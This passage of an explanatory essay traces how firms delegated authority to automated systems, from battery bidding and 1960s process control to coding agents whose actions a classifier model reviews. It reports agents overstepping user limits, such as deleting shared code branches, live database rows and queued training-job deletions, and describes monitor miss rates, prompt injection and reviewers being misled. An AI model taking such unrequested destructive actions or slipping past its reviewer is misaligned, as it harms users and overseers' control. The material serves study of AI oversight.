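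Battery owners would probably delegate bidding to this software even if they had few competitors. A battery that rebids every five minutes needs 288 bids a day, and a person approving each one would do little else. Fluence, which sells the automation, considers it nearly impossible to bid a battery efficiently and legally without some automation, because the rules require owners to keep the operator informed as the battery's charge changes. The number of bids supports that view, so in the game's terms s is large. Competition might still help explain why this software has more authority than PJM's rerouting software, which only makes recommendations, since battery owners have rivals and PJM doesn't.

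Bidding more often also does not necessarily give a battery an advantage over rivals. Modo Energy found that frequent rebidding did not raise capture rates, the share of available revenue that batteries earn. Batteries using the same software also had very different results.

Owners don't always want the software to have more authority when more money is at stake. Fluence reports that on several days of extreme prices in June 2025, many batteries rebid less often than usual and kept their prices within unusually narrow ranges. It attributes this to human traders taking a larger role. Bidding records could confirm the pattern but would not show who was responsible for it.

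A common rule may eventually limit all owners equally. In a March 2026 consultation paper, the AER (2026) saw benefit in requiring owners to test and certify each bidding model and to be able to suspend it at any time. The AER has since postponed further work on the guideline under review because changes to the underlying market rules are not yet settled. Its August bulletin treats bids as higher risk if they go straight to the market operator without the owner being able to check or adjust them. The bulletin has no legal force, but an owner is responsible for an unlawful bid whether a trader or a program made it.

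The consultation paper also raises a possibility that the two-firm game leaves out. If several owners use the same AI, their batteries might act like a single seller and push prices up. Both firms could then profit from delegating, at their customers' expense. Fluence replies that systems like its own, which optimise within fixed constraints, can't drift into collusion as freely learning algorithms might. That argument covers the software in use today, but the regulator expects machine learning to take a larger part in bidding.

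### Power plants before and after competition

From the mid-1990s, many US states opened electricity generation to competition, so plants that had belonged to monopolies began to bid against each other. Because the machines stayed the same, economists could study how competition affects a plant's operation.

*Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) estimated how much labour and other non-fuel spending a plant needed for a given output. Its sample covered fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999, according to Knowledge Problem's *Has Wholesale Power Competition Increased Efficiency at Generating Plants?*. Investor-owned plants in states that restructured cut these costs by 3–5% relative to other investor-owned plants, and by 6–12% relative to government and cooperative plants, which the reforms hardly affected.

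The size of the effect thus depends heavily on which plants are used to estimate what would have happened without reform. Fabrizio and colleagues also had to account for owners changing a plant's planned output when its productivity changed. Ignoring this nearly doubled some estimates. Since the data end in 1999, when several of the new markets had barely opened, part of the saving may have come from owners preparing for competition they did not yet face.

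Nuclear plants responded more strongly. Utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers, and Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associate the change with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly from shorter outages. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor restarts a week early, it produces another 168,000 megawatt-hours, worth about $10 million at $60 each. Unlike a regulated utility, an independent owner keeps that money. But the sales also left a few large companies owning many of the reactors, so the 10% includes any gains from those companies' experience and size.

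Both studies measure efficiency, not authority. A plant can employ fewer people or refuel faster while its operators approve the same actions as before. The findings support the game's assumption that owners respond to rivals, but delegation is one of many possible responses.

Competition may also have changed what an accident costs a reactor's owner. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors before and after their sale and found that safety improved. Her explanation, in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, is that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. An owner who depends on power sales loses income whenever a reactor is shut down. A later paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several data and method problems in this line of research and found a much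 smaller effect, which was not statistically significant in data from before 2008.

The fear that competition would make nuclear owners careless was wrong, even if safety only stayed the same. The game holds c fixed, but competition can raise c when an accident immediately stops sales, though not when the harm is slow or falls on other people.

### Refineries and power stations around 1960

Around 1960, oil and chemical companies and electric utilities were all starting to use digital computers in their plants. Unlike the oil and chemical companies, most utilities had no competitors. At first, the computers gave operators guidance. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) describes an arrangement in which instruments send temperatures, pressures and flows straight to the computer, which calculates yields and catalyst use. The operator uses these figures to adjust the controls on the panel.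 Closing the loop meant letting the computer make the adjustments.

In 1959, Texaco put a computer called the RW-300 in control of a polymerization process, which joins small molecules into larger ones, at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* reports that the computer raised efficiency and reduced the cost of replacing catalyst. By 1960, Monsanto had a computer controlling an ammonia plant in Louisiana. Louisiana Power & Light was also using a computer at its Sterlington power station in the state at about that time, but *The Operational Information System and Automation of Sterlington Steam Electric Station* (Reine, 1960) describes a system for scanning and logging data.

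As the game predicts, competitive firms delegated while a monopoly did not. But the contrast is weaker than it looks, because Texaco would have benefited from cheaper catalyst whatever other refineries did, so its reason to delegate need not have involved its rivals. Utilities were also not far behind, since they were using computers for automatic generation control by 1965.

The early examples also make industry look more automated than it was. Stout and Williams (1995), in *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control*, find control computers in almost every process industry by the mid-1960s. Yet *Industrial Process Control* (1963), a vendor's paper, called their use "surprisingly restricted" and expected general acceptance to take many years. Both can be true if most industries had a few control computers but most plants had none. According to *Westinghouse Engineer* (1961),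 a manufacturer's magazine, one reason for the limited use was that many processes did not suit computer control, and a computer was impractical unless it brought a clear benefit, such as a better product or higher output.

### Algorithmic trading

Financial trading fits the game much better. When news moves a price, the first trader to react makes the profitable trade, and much of that gain is a loss for other firms, since a slower trader may still have an offer open at the old price.

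Delegation spread quickly in financial trading. *Rise of the Machines* (2014), by Alain Chaboud, Benjamin Chiquoine and colleagues, examines EBS, an electronic platform on which banks trade currencies. Computers began placing their own orders on it in 2003. By the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of about 60% of trading between the dollar and the euro or the yen, and about 80% of euro-yen trading. In a 2010 review of market structure, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote that estimates typically put high-frequency trading at half or more of share trading volume. High-frequency firms use very fast computers to trade many times a day, and nobody approves the individual orders.

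The four years on EBS are counted from when the platform first allowed computer trading, so they measure how fast firms delegated once they had permission. They are not the full delegation lag, because traders had used programs on stock markets since the 1980s.

The New York Stock Exchange shows how a firm that relies on people can lose business to competitors. In January 2005, when the specialists who managed trading on its floor still had a central role, it handled 79% of trading in the shares listed on it and took about ten seconds to fill a small order. By October 2009 it had automated and needed less than a second, but its share of the trading had dropped to 25%, according to the same SEC review. Regulation, as well as competition, contributed to the drop. Under rules that took full effect in 2007, other exchanges had to respect a better price in New York only if computers could trade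 on it immediately, which put human handling at a disadvantage.

Some evidence also suggests that the gains cancel out. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examined moments when two investments that track the same US share index briefly differed in price. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on speed to compete for the same profits. The competing firms were already using computers to trade by then, so the study describes a race that continued after delegation.

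Trading firms kept delegating despite the Flash Crash of 2010 and Knight Capital's losses in 2012, but regulators did stop brokers from gaining speed by skipping checks. Some brokers had let clients send orders directly to an exchange unchecked, which was faster than checking them first. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring all brokers with market access to check orders automatically against credit and other limits. Brokers no longer lost business by checking orders, and the rule did not require a person to approve them.

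### Rivals without delegation, and delegation without rivals

Strong competition did not have the same effect throughout finance. Corporate bond dealers still negotiated many trades by phone or message long after computers had taken over share trading. A particular bond may not trade for days, so software has few recent prices to work from and a fast reaction is less valuable. In the game, these conditions reduce the 3 and increase c.

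Staff can also take authority back after managers have delegated it to a machine. *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), a memoir of computing at a paper company, describes an IBM 1800 computer that adjusted the settings of the mills' analog controllers. The optimising programs worked, but visitors to the control rooms often found operators running the process by hand, and the computer ended up doing little more than recording data. Paper companies have plenty of competitors, but an operator on a night shift isn't competing with another mill and will have to deal with the consequences if the computer makes a mistake.

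Some monopolies delegated early, as utilities did with governors, protective relays and automatic generation control. Competition also did not put the independent owners of nuclear plants ahead in switching to digital reactor protection, although that upgrade took no authority from operators. Oconee switched first, and it belongs to a regulated utility in a state that never restructured its electricity market.

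Across all these cases, the kind of task predicts delegation better than the number of rivals does. Competition seems to matter most where it rewards speed, as in share trading.

### Do firms give agents authority because their rivals do?

In the IBM Institute for Business Value's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. But a firm can buy an AI agent and still approve everything it does. When the research firm Gartner surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, 75% said their organisations were piloting or deploying some kind of AI agent, or had already done so. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that would work without human oversight.

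The surveys covered different people and used different questions, and agents have improved a great deal since. Still, the gap between 75% and 15% suggests that in 2025, fear of falling behind made firms much more willing to adopt agents than to trust them to work alone.

AI developers have been more explicit about responding to each other. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make OpenAI's response less automatic than in the game, but its caution still depends on a rival's behaviour. However, the policy covers the safeguards on a model before release, not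 whether a customer keeps an approval step.

The clearest account for 2026 of why firms delegated comes from Australia's electricity market, though it concerns bidding software rather than general-purpose agents. In its August bulletin, the regulator attributes the growth of auto-bidding to new types of plant, a large increase in market participants, and the move to five-minute settlement, which pays owners according to the price in each five-minute interval. Only the increase in participants has much to do with rivalry, and it may matter mainly because smaller companies can't afford many traders.

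A direct test would follow firms that use the same AI model and face the same liability, and check whether they drop approval steps sooner if a competitor has already done so. Outsiders would find this hard to do because firms rarely publish their approval settings. A firm that drops approval steps because its staff are tired of reviewing harmless requests also looks the same as one that drops them to keep up with a rival.

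## How coding agents came to act without approval of each step

Companies that sell coding agents can see from usage records how much their customers let the agents do without asking for approval. Anthropic has published the most about its agent, Claude Code. Claude Code is therefore the best-documented case of people giving authority to frontier AI, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which earns more when the agent does more.

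### Eighteen months to a new default

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. DevClass' *Anthropic previews Claude Code* described a research preview that could add features, write tests and create pull requests, proposed changes that someone usually reviews before they are added to the main code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the original default as read-only, meaning Claude Code could look at files but had to ask before changing one or running almost any command. Users could turn off every prompt with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions".

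In March 2026 Anthropic added a third choice, auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It was first available as a preview for teams (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August it became the default for most individual and team accounts (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

| Date | Change | Time since release |
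|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Code asks before almost every change or command | None |
| 24 March 2026 | Auto mode opens as a preview on team plans | 13 months |
| 10 July 2026 | Auto mode opens to all users | Over 16 months |
| 14 August 2026 | New sessions on individual and team plans start in auto mode | Almost 18 months |
| By November 2026 | New sessions start in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions | At most 21 months |

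On 22 October Anthropic said that the following week it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps, again starting with individual and team plans. People use some of those apps for work other than programming.

If routine use began when auto mode became the default, the delegation lag for everyday coding was about 18 months. The end date could be earlier, because many users had already turned off approval prompts. The start date could also be earlier, because Auto-GPT, a hobby project, let a model run commands in a loop in March 2023. Counting from then, the lag was almost three and a half years, but Auto-GPT was so unreliable that it barely counts as a working demonstration. Even the longer lag is much shorter than the roughly 45 years that grid operators have used contingency analysis for advice.

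### What users had already delegated

Claude Code still asked for approval by default in February 2026, when Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of millions of interactions with its models. The study reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

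The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that people learn to supervise differently, with beginners checking each action in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Authority thus moves from "acts after approval" to something close to "acts unless stopped", although Claude doesn't announce each action and wait for a veto.

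The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. The study covered people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions was a very heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users may also have given Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake (32%), so many interruptions had little to do with preventing damage.

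By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Many had written standing rules that approved any program in a common language such as Python, which is nearly the same as approving everything. Auto mode added a check that these users had been working without.

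### Approval becomes a habit

Users who kept the prompts approved 97% of them. Because most commands are harmless, this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

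Better evidence comes from researchers who don't sell a coding agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among developers who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a gap small enough to be chance.

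Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often developers used agents and how long they had been using them. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving most types of action with less scrutiny than other developers did.

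These percentages are rough because the developers reported their own behaviour and the researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mainly because people answered too quickly or failed other quality checks. Still, the survey suggests that approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading, is not limited to a careless minority.

Fatigue also makes approval rates a risky measure of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or because they need to keep working. The prompts can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and links 31 to prompts that didn't make clear what a command would do to the user's files. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to approve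 everything. Such reports can't show how often these accidents happen, because people don't report unattended sessions that go well.

### A second model in the reviewer's place

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three groups, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code.
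3. Most other actions, including commands and anything that uses the internet, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that either passes or blocks each one.

The classifier checks whether the action is a dangerous type, such as permanently deleting data or sending it outside the company, and whether the user asked for it. In one incident Anthropic recorded, a user told Claude to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. Claude began deleting branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Auto mode should block that because the request was vague and the deletion was hard to reverse.

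When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running from a script with nobody to ask, it stops.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower one rechecks whatever the first has stopped. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first had stopped. In a set of 52 real cases where Claude had tried to do more than the user had allowed, the full system missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the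 user.

With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 dangerous actions without a miss, and the same arithmetic makes language models hard to approve for a control room. Cases of dangerous actions are hard to collect because Claude has to attempt one in a real session and somebody has to notice.

Auto mode counts as "acts within limits" on the scale of authority. But its limits are less predictable than those of grid equipment, so the case for relying on it depends on measured error rates.

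### Did the classifier do better than people?

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it would measure. They worked in a test environment, approving or rejecting Claude's requests. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

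The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them was right, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

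Anthropic sells the product, ran the study and published the results. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably check commands more carefully, though the survey by Wu and colleagues is a reason not to expect too much. The headline comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result is useful only alongside the false-alarm rate, and the 0.4% figure for that rate comes from separate tests of an earlier version.

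Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes about AI, accepts that having a classifier check actions is better than asking people to approve them all day. But he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

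Anthropic had commissioned one outside test of this risk, from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but these were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, which is weaker evidence than 720 different scenarios. The same models also resisted almost every attempt with auto mode off, so the test shows more about the models than about the classifier.

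The second comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Anthropic had a model grade how much harm Claude had done and whether the user had asked for it. Claude did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

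Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random. People with riskier projects may have kept manual approval for that reason, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The flagging could also distort the result. Suppose each mode had 10 sessions with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they flag attempts that the classifier has blocked. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. Anthropic reports only the shares, so readers can't rule this out.

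The experiment with paid testers is the stronger of the two because every command went to both a person and the classifier. It is convincing evidence that people who approve one prompt after another review them poorly, but much weaker evidence about a developer who gets two prompts a day and reads both.

### Codex and Copilot CLI

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where a program can work without affecting anything outside it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's own computer by default has no network access and can write only within the current project. It can edit files and run commands within those limits without asking, but it needs approval to go beyond them.

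In April 2026, a month after Anthropic's preview, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which sends those remaining requests to a separate agent. The limits of the sandbox stay the same and only the reviewer changes (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would all have gone to a person without Auto-review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found another way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

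In that sample, the sandbox had already removed the approval step from about 93% of actions before a model took over reviewing. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, and Anthropic found that using it cut approval prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A sandbox is closer to the fixed limits that utilities place on automatic controls, because it restricts what a command can reach whatever the agent is trying to do.

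Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewing agent caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which Codex did more than the user wanted. They also warn that testers misled the agent into approving commands and that it can't be relied on to catch a model that hides its intentions.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, another command-line agent, gives users a simpler way to avoid prompts. They can grant permission once for a whole session or turn off approvals altogether. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes the second option as the least secure design. Delegating in this way requires no new technology.

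Anthropic and OpenAI released their automated reviewers close together, so competition may have hurried them. But both companies also say that users were turning off all protection or writing rules that approved almost anything, which would have been a reason to act even without a rival.

### Why software moved faster

Anthropic gave auto mode to most of its customers by changing the default mode for new sessions. Nobody had to buy equipment, shut down a plant or apply for a licence. Users who had chosen a different default could keep it, and an administrator could turn auto mode off. Users who did nothing ended up delegating, whereas before August they would have kept approving each action.

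The rules can also change within days. The changelog for Claude Code from Anthropic (2026) lists seven releases between 30 October and 10 November 2026, several of which changed what the agent could do without approval. On 3 November Anthropic added a prompt before certain actions that would send the user's email address over the network. On 9 November it replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal that covered fewer cases, so that other commands would no longer pause. Anthropic can withdraw authority just as quickly, because it can switch off auto mode from its own servers.

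Mistakes in software are often easy to correct, which makes delegation less risky to try. A developer can run the code, compare it with the previous version and discard it before any customer sees it. Anthropic used Claude to estimate that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, in a sample that wasn't limited to programming. That is still about 8,000 of the million or so actions in the sample. Coding agents can also reach live databases and cloud computers, where a deletion may be permanent.

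Approval fatigue further strengthens the case for delegation, because it makes the user's review less effective. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and 100 of them are dangerous. A reviewer who performs like the paid testers lets 86 of them through, while a classifier that catches 89% lets through 11. Replacing that reviewer with the classifier makes a serious failure less likely, so delegation is worthwhile even if it saves no time. But replacing a reviewer who catches 95% would let through 11 dangerous actions instead of 5.

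Anthropic accepts this point and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. Few people can stay that careful when they get hundreds of prompts a day. Grid operators have fewer recommendations to judge, so the paid testers' results are not evidence that an operator's approval is worthless.

Time savings also favour delegation, though Anthropic's figure for them is weak. Among team and enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, people who used it shipped about 25% more pull requests, but companies and developers already keen on agents may have been the first to switch it on.

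### Where people kept the decision

Large organisations got the change later, though the delay for enterprise accounts lasted months at most. In August, auto mode was still optional for those accounts and for customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, so that administrators had time to review it. By November it was the starting mode on every plan and provider for people using a recent version, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Organisations that have set up Claude Code to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still started in manual mode, as did automated scripts that didn't specify a mode.

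Anthropic also continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The 18-month lag therefore applies to ordinary project work. The lag for the most consequential changes hasn't ended, because Anthropic doesn't yet treat unattended action on them as routine. Developers seem to agree, as 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

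People now often approve an agent's finished work instead of each command. Adobe uses auto mode for agents that build and check web pages, and Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight. At both companies, people then review the pull requests, according to Anthropic. But 69% of the developers in the survey said line-by-line reading could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

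Users have also granted less authority than models could apparently handle, a gap that Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". In its February study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the peak in early January, only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had estimated that one of Anthropic's models could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

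Those numbers can't measure the size of the gap, because METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task and Anthropic's is the time Claude worked. A model may finish a five-hour task in minutes. Anthropic's better argument is that the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025, without jumping when a new model came out. If capability had been the only limit, each new model should have produced a jump. The steady growth suggests that autonomy also depended on trust, habits or improvements to the product. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments about unused capability, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft would all benefit if customers believed them.

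An agent's authority also depends heavily on who is using it. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the ratings, while average differences between activities accounted for about 2%. Most of the rest was unexplained. On the grid, by contrast, the kind of task largely determined which controls were automated early. Programmers can each give the same agent a different amount of authority, whereas a utility's engineers set a control's authority once for everyone on shift.

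### Inside the AI laboratories

AI developers have delegated a lot to their own agents. Auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic, and staff told Willison that almost everyone there uses it. Sessions with Auto-review made up most of OpenAI's own use of the Codex desktop app by the end of April 2026, according to Trębacz and colleagues. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorized them clearly enough.

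These agents can do serious damage when they have access to the computers that train new models. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. Anthropic says auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with people delegating more as results improve, though staff may also have learned over those four months which tasks to give it.

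In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A rise that steep in six months probably reflects a real change, but the exact percentage depends on how those models distinguish leading from helping.

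In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But a researcher who corrects an agent halfway through a task may never have approved its individual steps, so an agent that often needs help can still have a great deal of authority.

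## How much authority AI holds in the rest of the economy

Most firms don't sell software, and many of them can automate a decision without asking a regulator. If those firms have also given AI little authority, that strongly supports the slow-diffusion view, because regulation would not explain the delay. Surveys show that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They provide much less evidence about what the AI may do without human approval, because very few include a question about it.

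### Use and spending

For its main survey on AI, the US Census Bureau sends questions to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a sample of 1.2 million. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that had rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a US research group. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounting, and the share was 17.3%. Most of that jump must come from the new wording, so the old and new figures aren't directly comparable.

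Use has grown steadily since, to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The question then changed again when an executive order led the Census Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). The first two results after the change were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

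AI use varies widely around the national figure, depending on firm size and sector. Willison calculates that recent use averaged 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 21–24% among firms with fewer than 50. In May, about 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of extra questions that the Bureau asked last winter, finds that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

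Firms have also predicted their own AI adoption well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June roughly that share were using it, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Last winter, firms expected use to reach 22% within six months, and it was 21.7% in late June. Firms appear to be carrying out their plans at an ordinary pace.

All of these figures measure use. A shop whose owner drafts an advert with a chatbot counts as a user, and so does a lender whose software refuses loans by itself.

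Other surveys find that AI use is more widespread but no more intensive. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that the share of US workers using generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025.

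Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) uses spending data and gives a different estimate, reporting that 46.6% of businesses were using AI in January. Ramp sells corporate cards, and its customers may be unusually keen on new software. Payment data also excludes firms that use only free tools, and it doesn't show whether a subscription is for a writing assistant or an agent that sends invoices.

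### Agents in large firms

McKinsey's yearly survey is more relevant because it covers agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were "scaling" agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before.

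Agents are still rare within any one function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents were scaling them in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The 40% therefore includes many organisations that have agents in one or two functions.

McKinsey defines an agent as a system "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which describes the system's capability rather than its authority. McKinsey also asked organisations whether they had determined when a model's output needs human validation. Those that profited most from AI were more likely to have done so, but this doesn't show how often they decided that human validation was unnecessary.

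Small firms may not have decided how much authority to give AI. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme in August 2026, and 86% used AI. About 74% of those users had no formal policy on how employees may use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), so most of the firms without a policy are using chatbots. But if agents reach these firms through software they already own, no one is in place to require approval of the agents' actions.

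### The few direct measures of authority

Gartner's 2025 survey is one of the few to cover authority directly. It found that 15% of managers were at least considering agents that work without human oversight. That figure includes firms that were only considering such agents, so the share using them was smaller. In the same year, the consultancy Capgemini found that the share of executives at large companies who trusted fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year.

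Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents examined behaviour rather than opinions. Nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's API were for software engineering, and fields such as customer service, sales and finance each accounted for a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. Agents took up to 27% of the actions with no sign of a person's involvement, which is a good deal of authority.

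But Claude made these estimates from the requests that Anthropic could see, so they could miss a company's review of an agent's work in its own system. A person counted as "involved" might only have set the task. The study also counts actions, so one busy coding agent can count for more than a hundred small firms. It does show that unsupervised agents outside software made up a small part of Anthropic's traffic at the beginning of the year.

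| Measure | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any function, autumn 2026 | 25% | Use |
| US workers using generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% | Use |
| Businesses paying for AI in one card company's data, January 2026 | 46.6% | Spending |
| Large organisations scaling agents, mid-2026 | 40% | Use |
| Organisations reporting any effect on profit, mid-2026 | 37% | Financial result |
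| Managers at least considering agents without oversight, mid-2025 | 15% | Authority, including plans |
| Agent actions with no apparent human involvement, early 2026 | Up to 27% | Authority, about half of it in software |

### Systems that already decide alone

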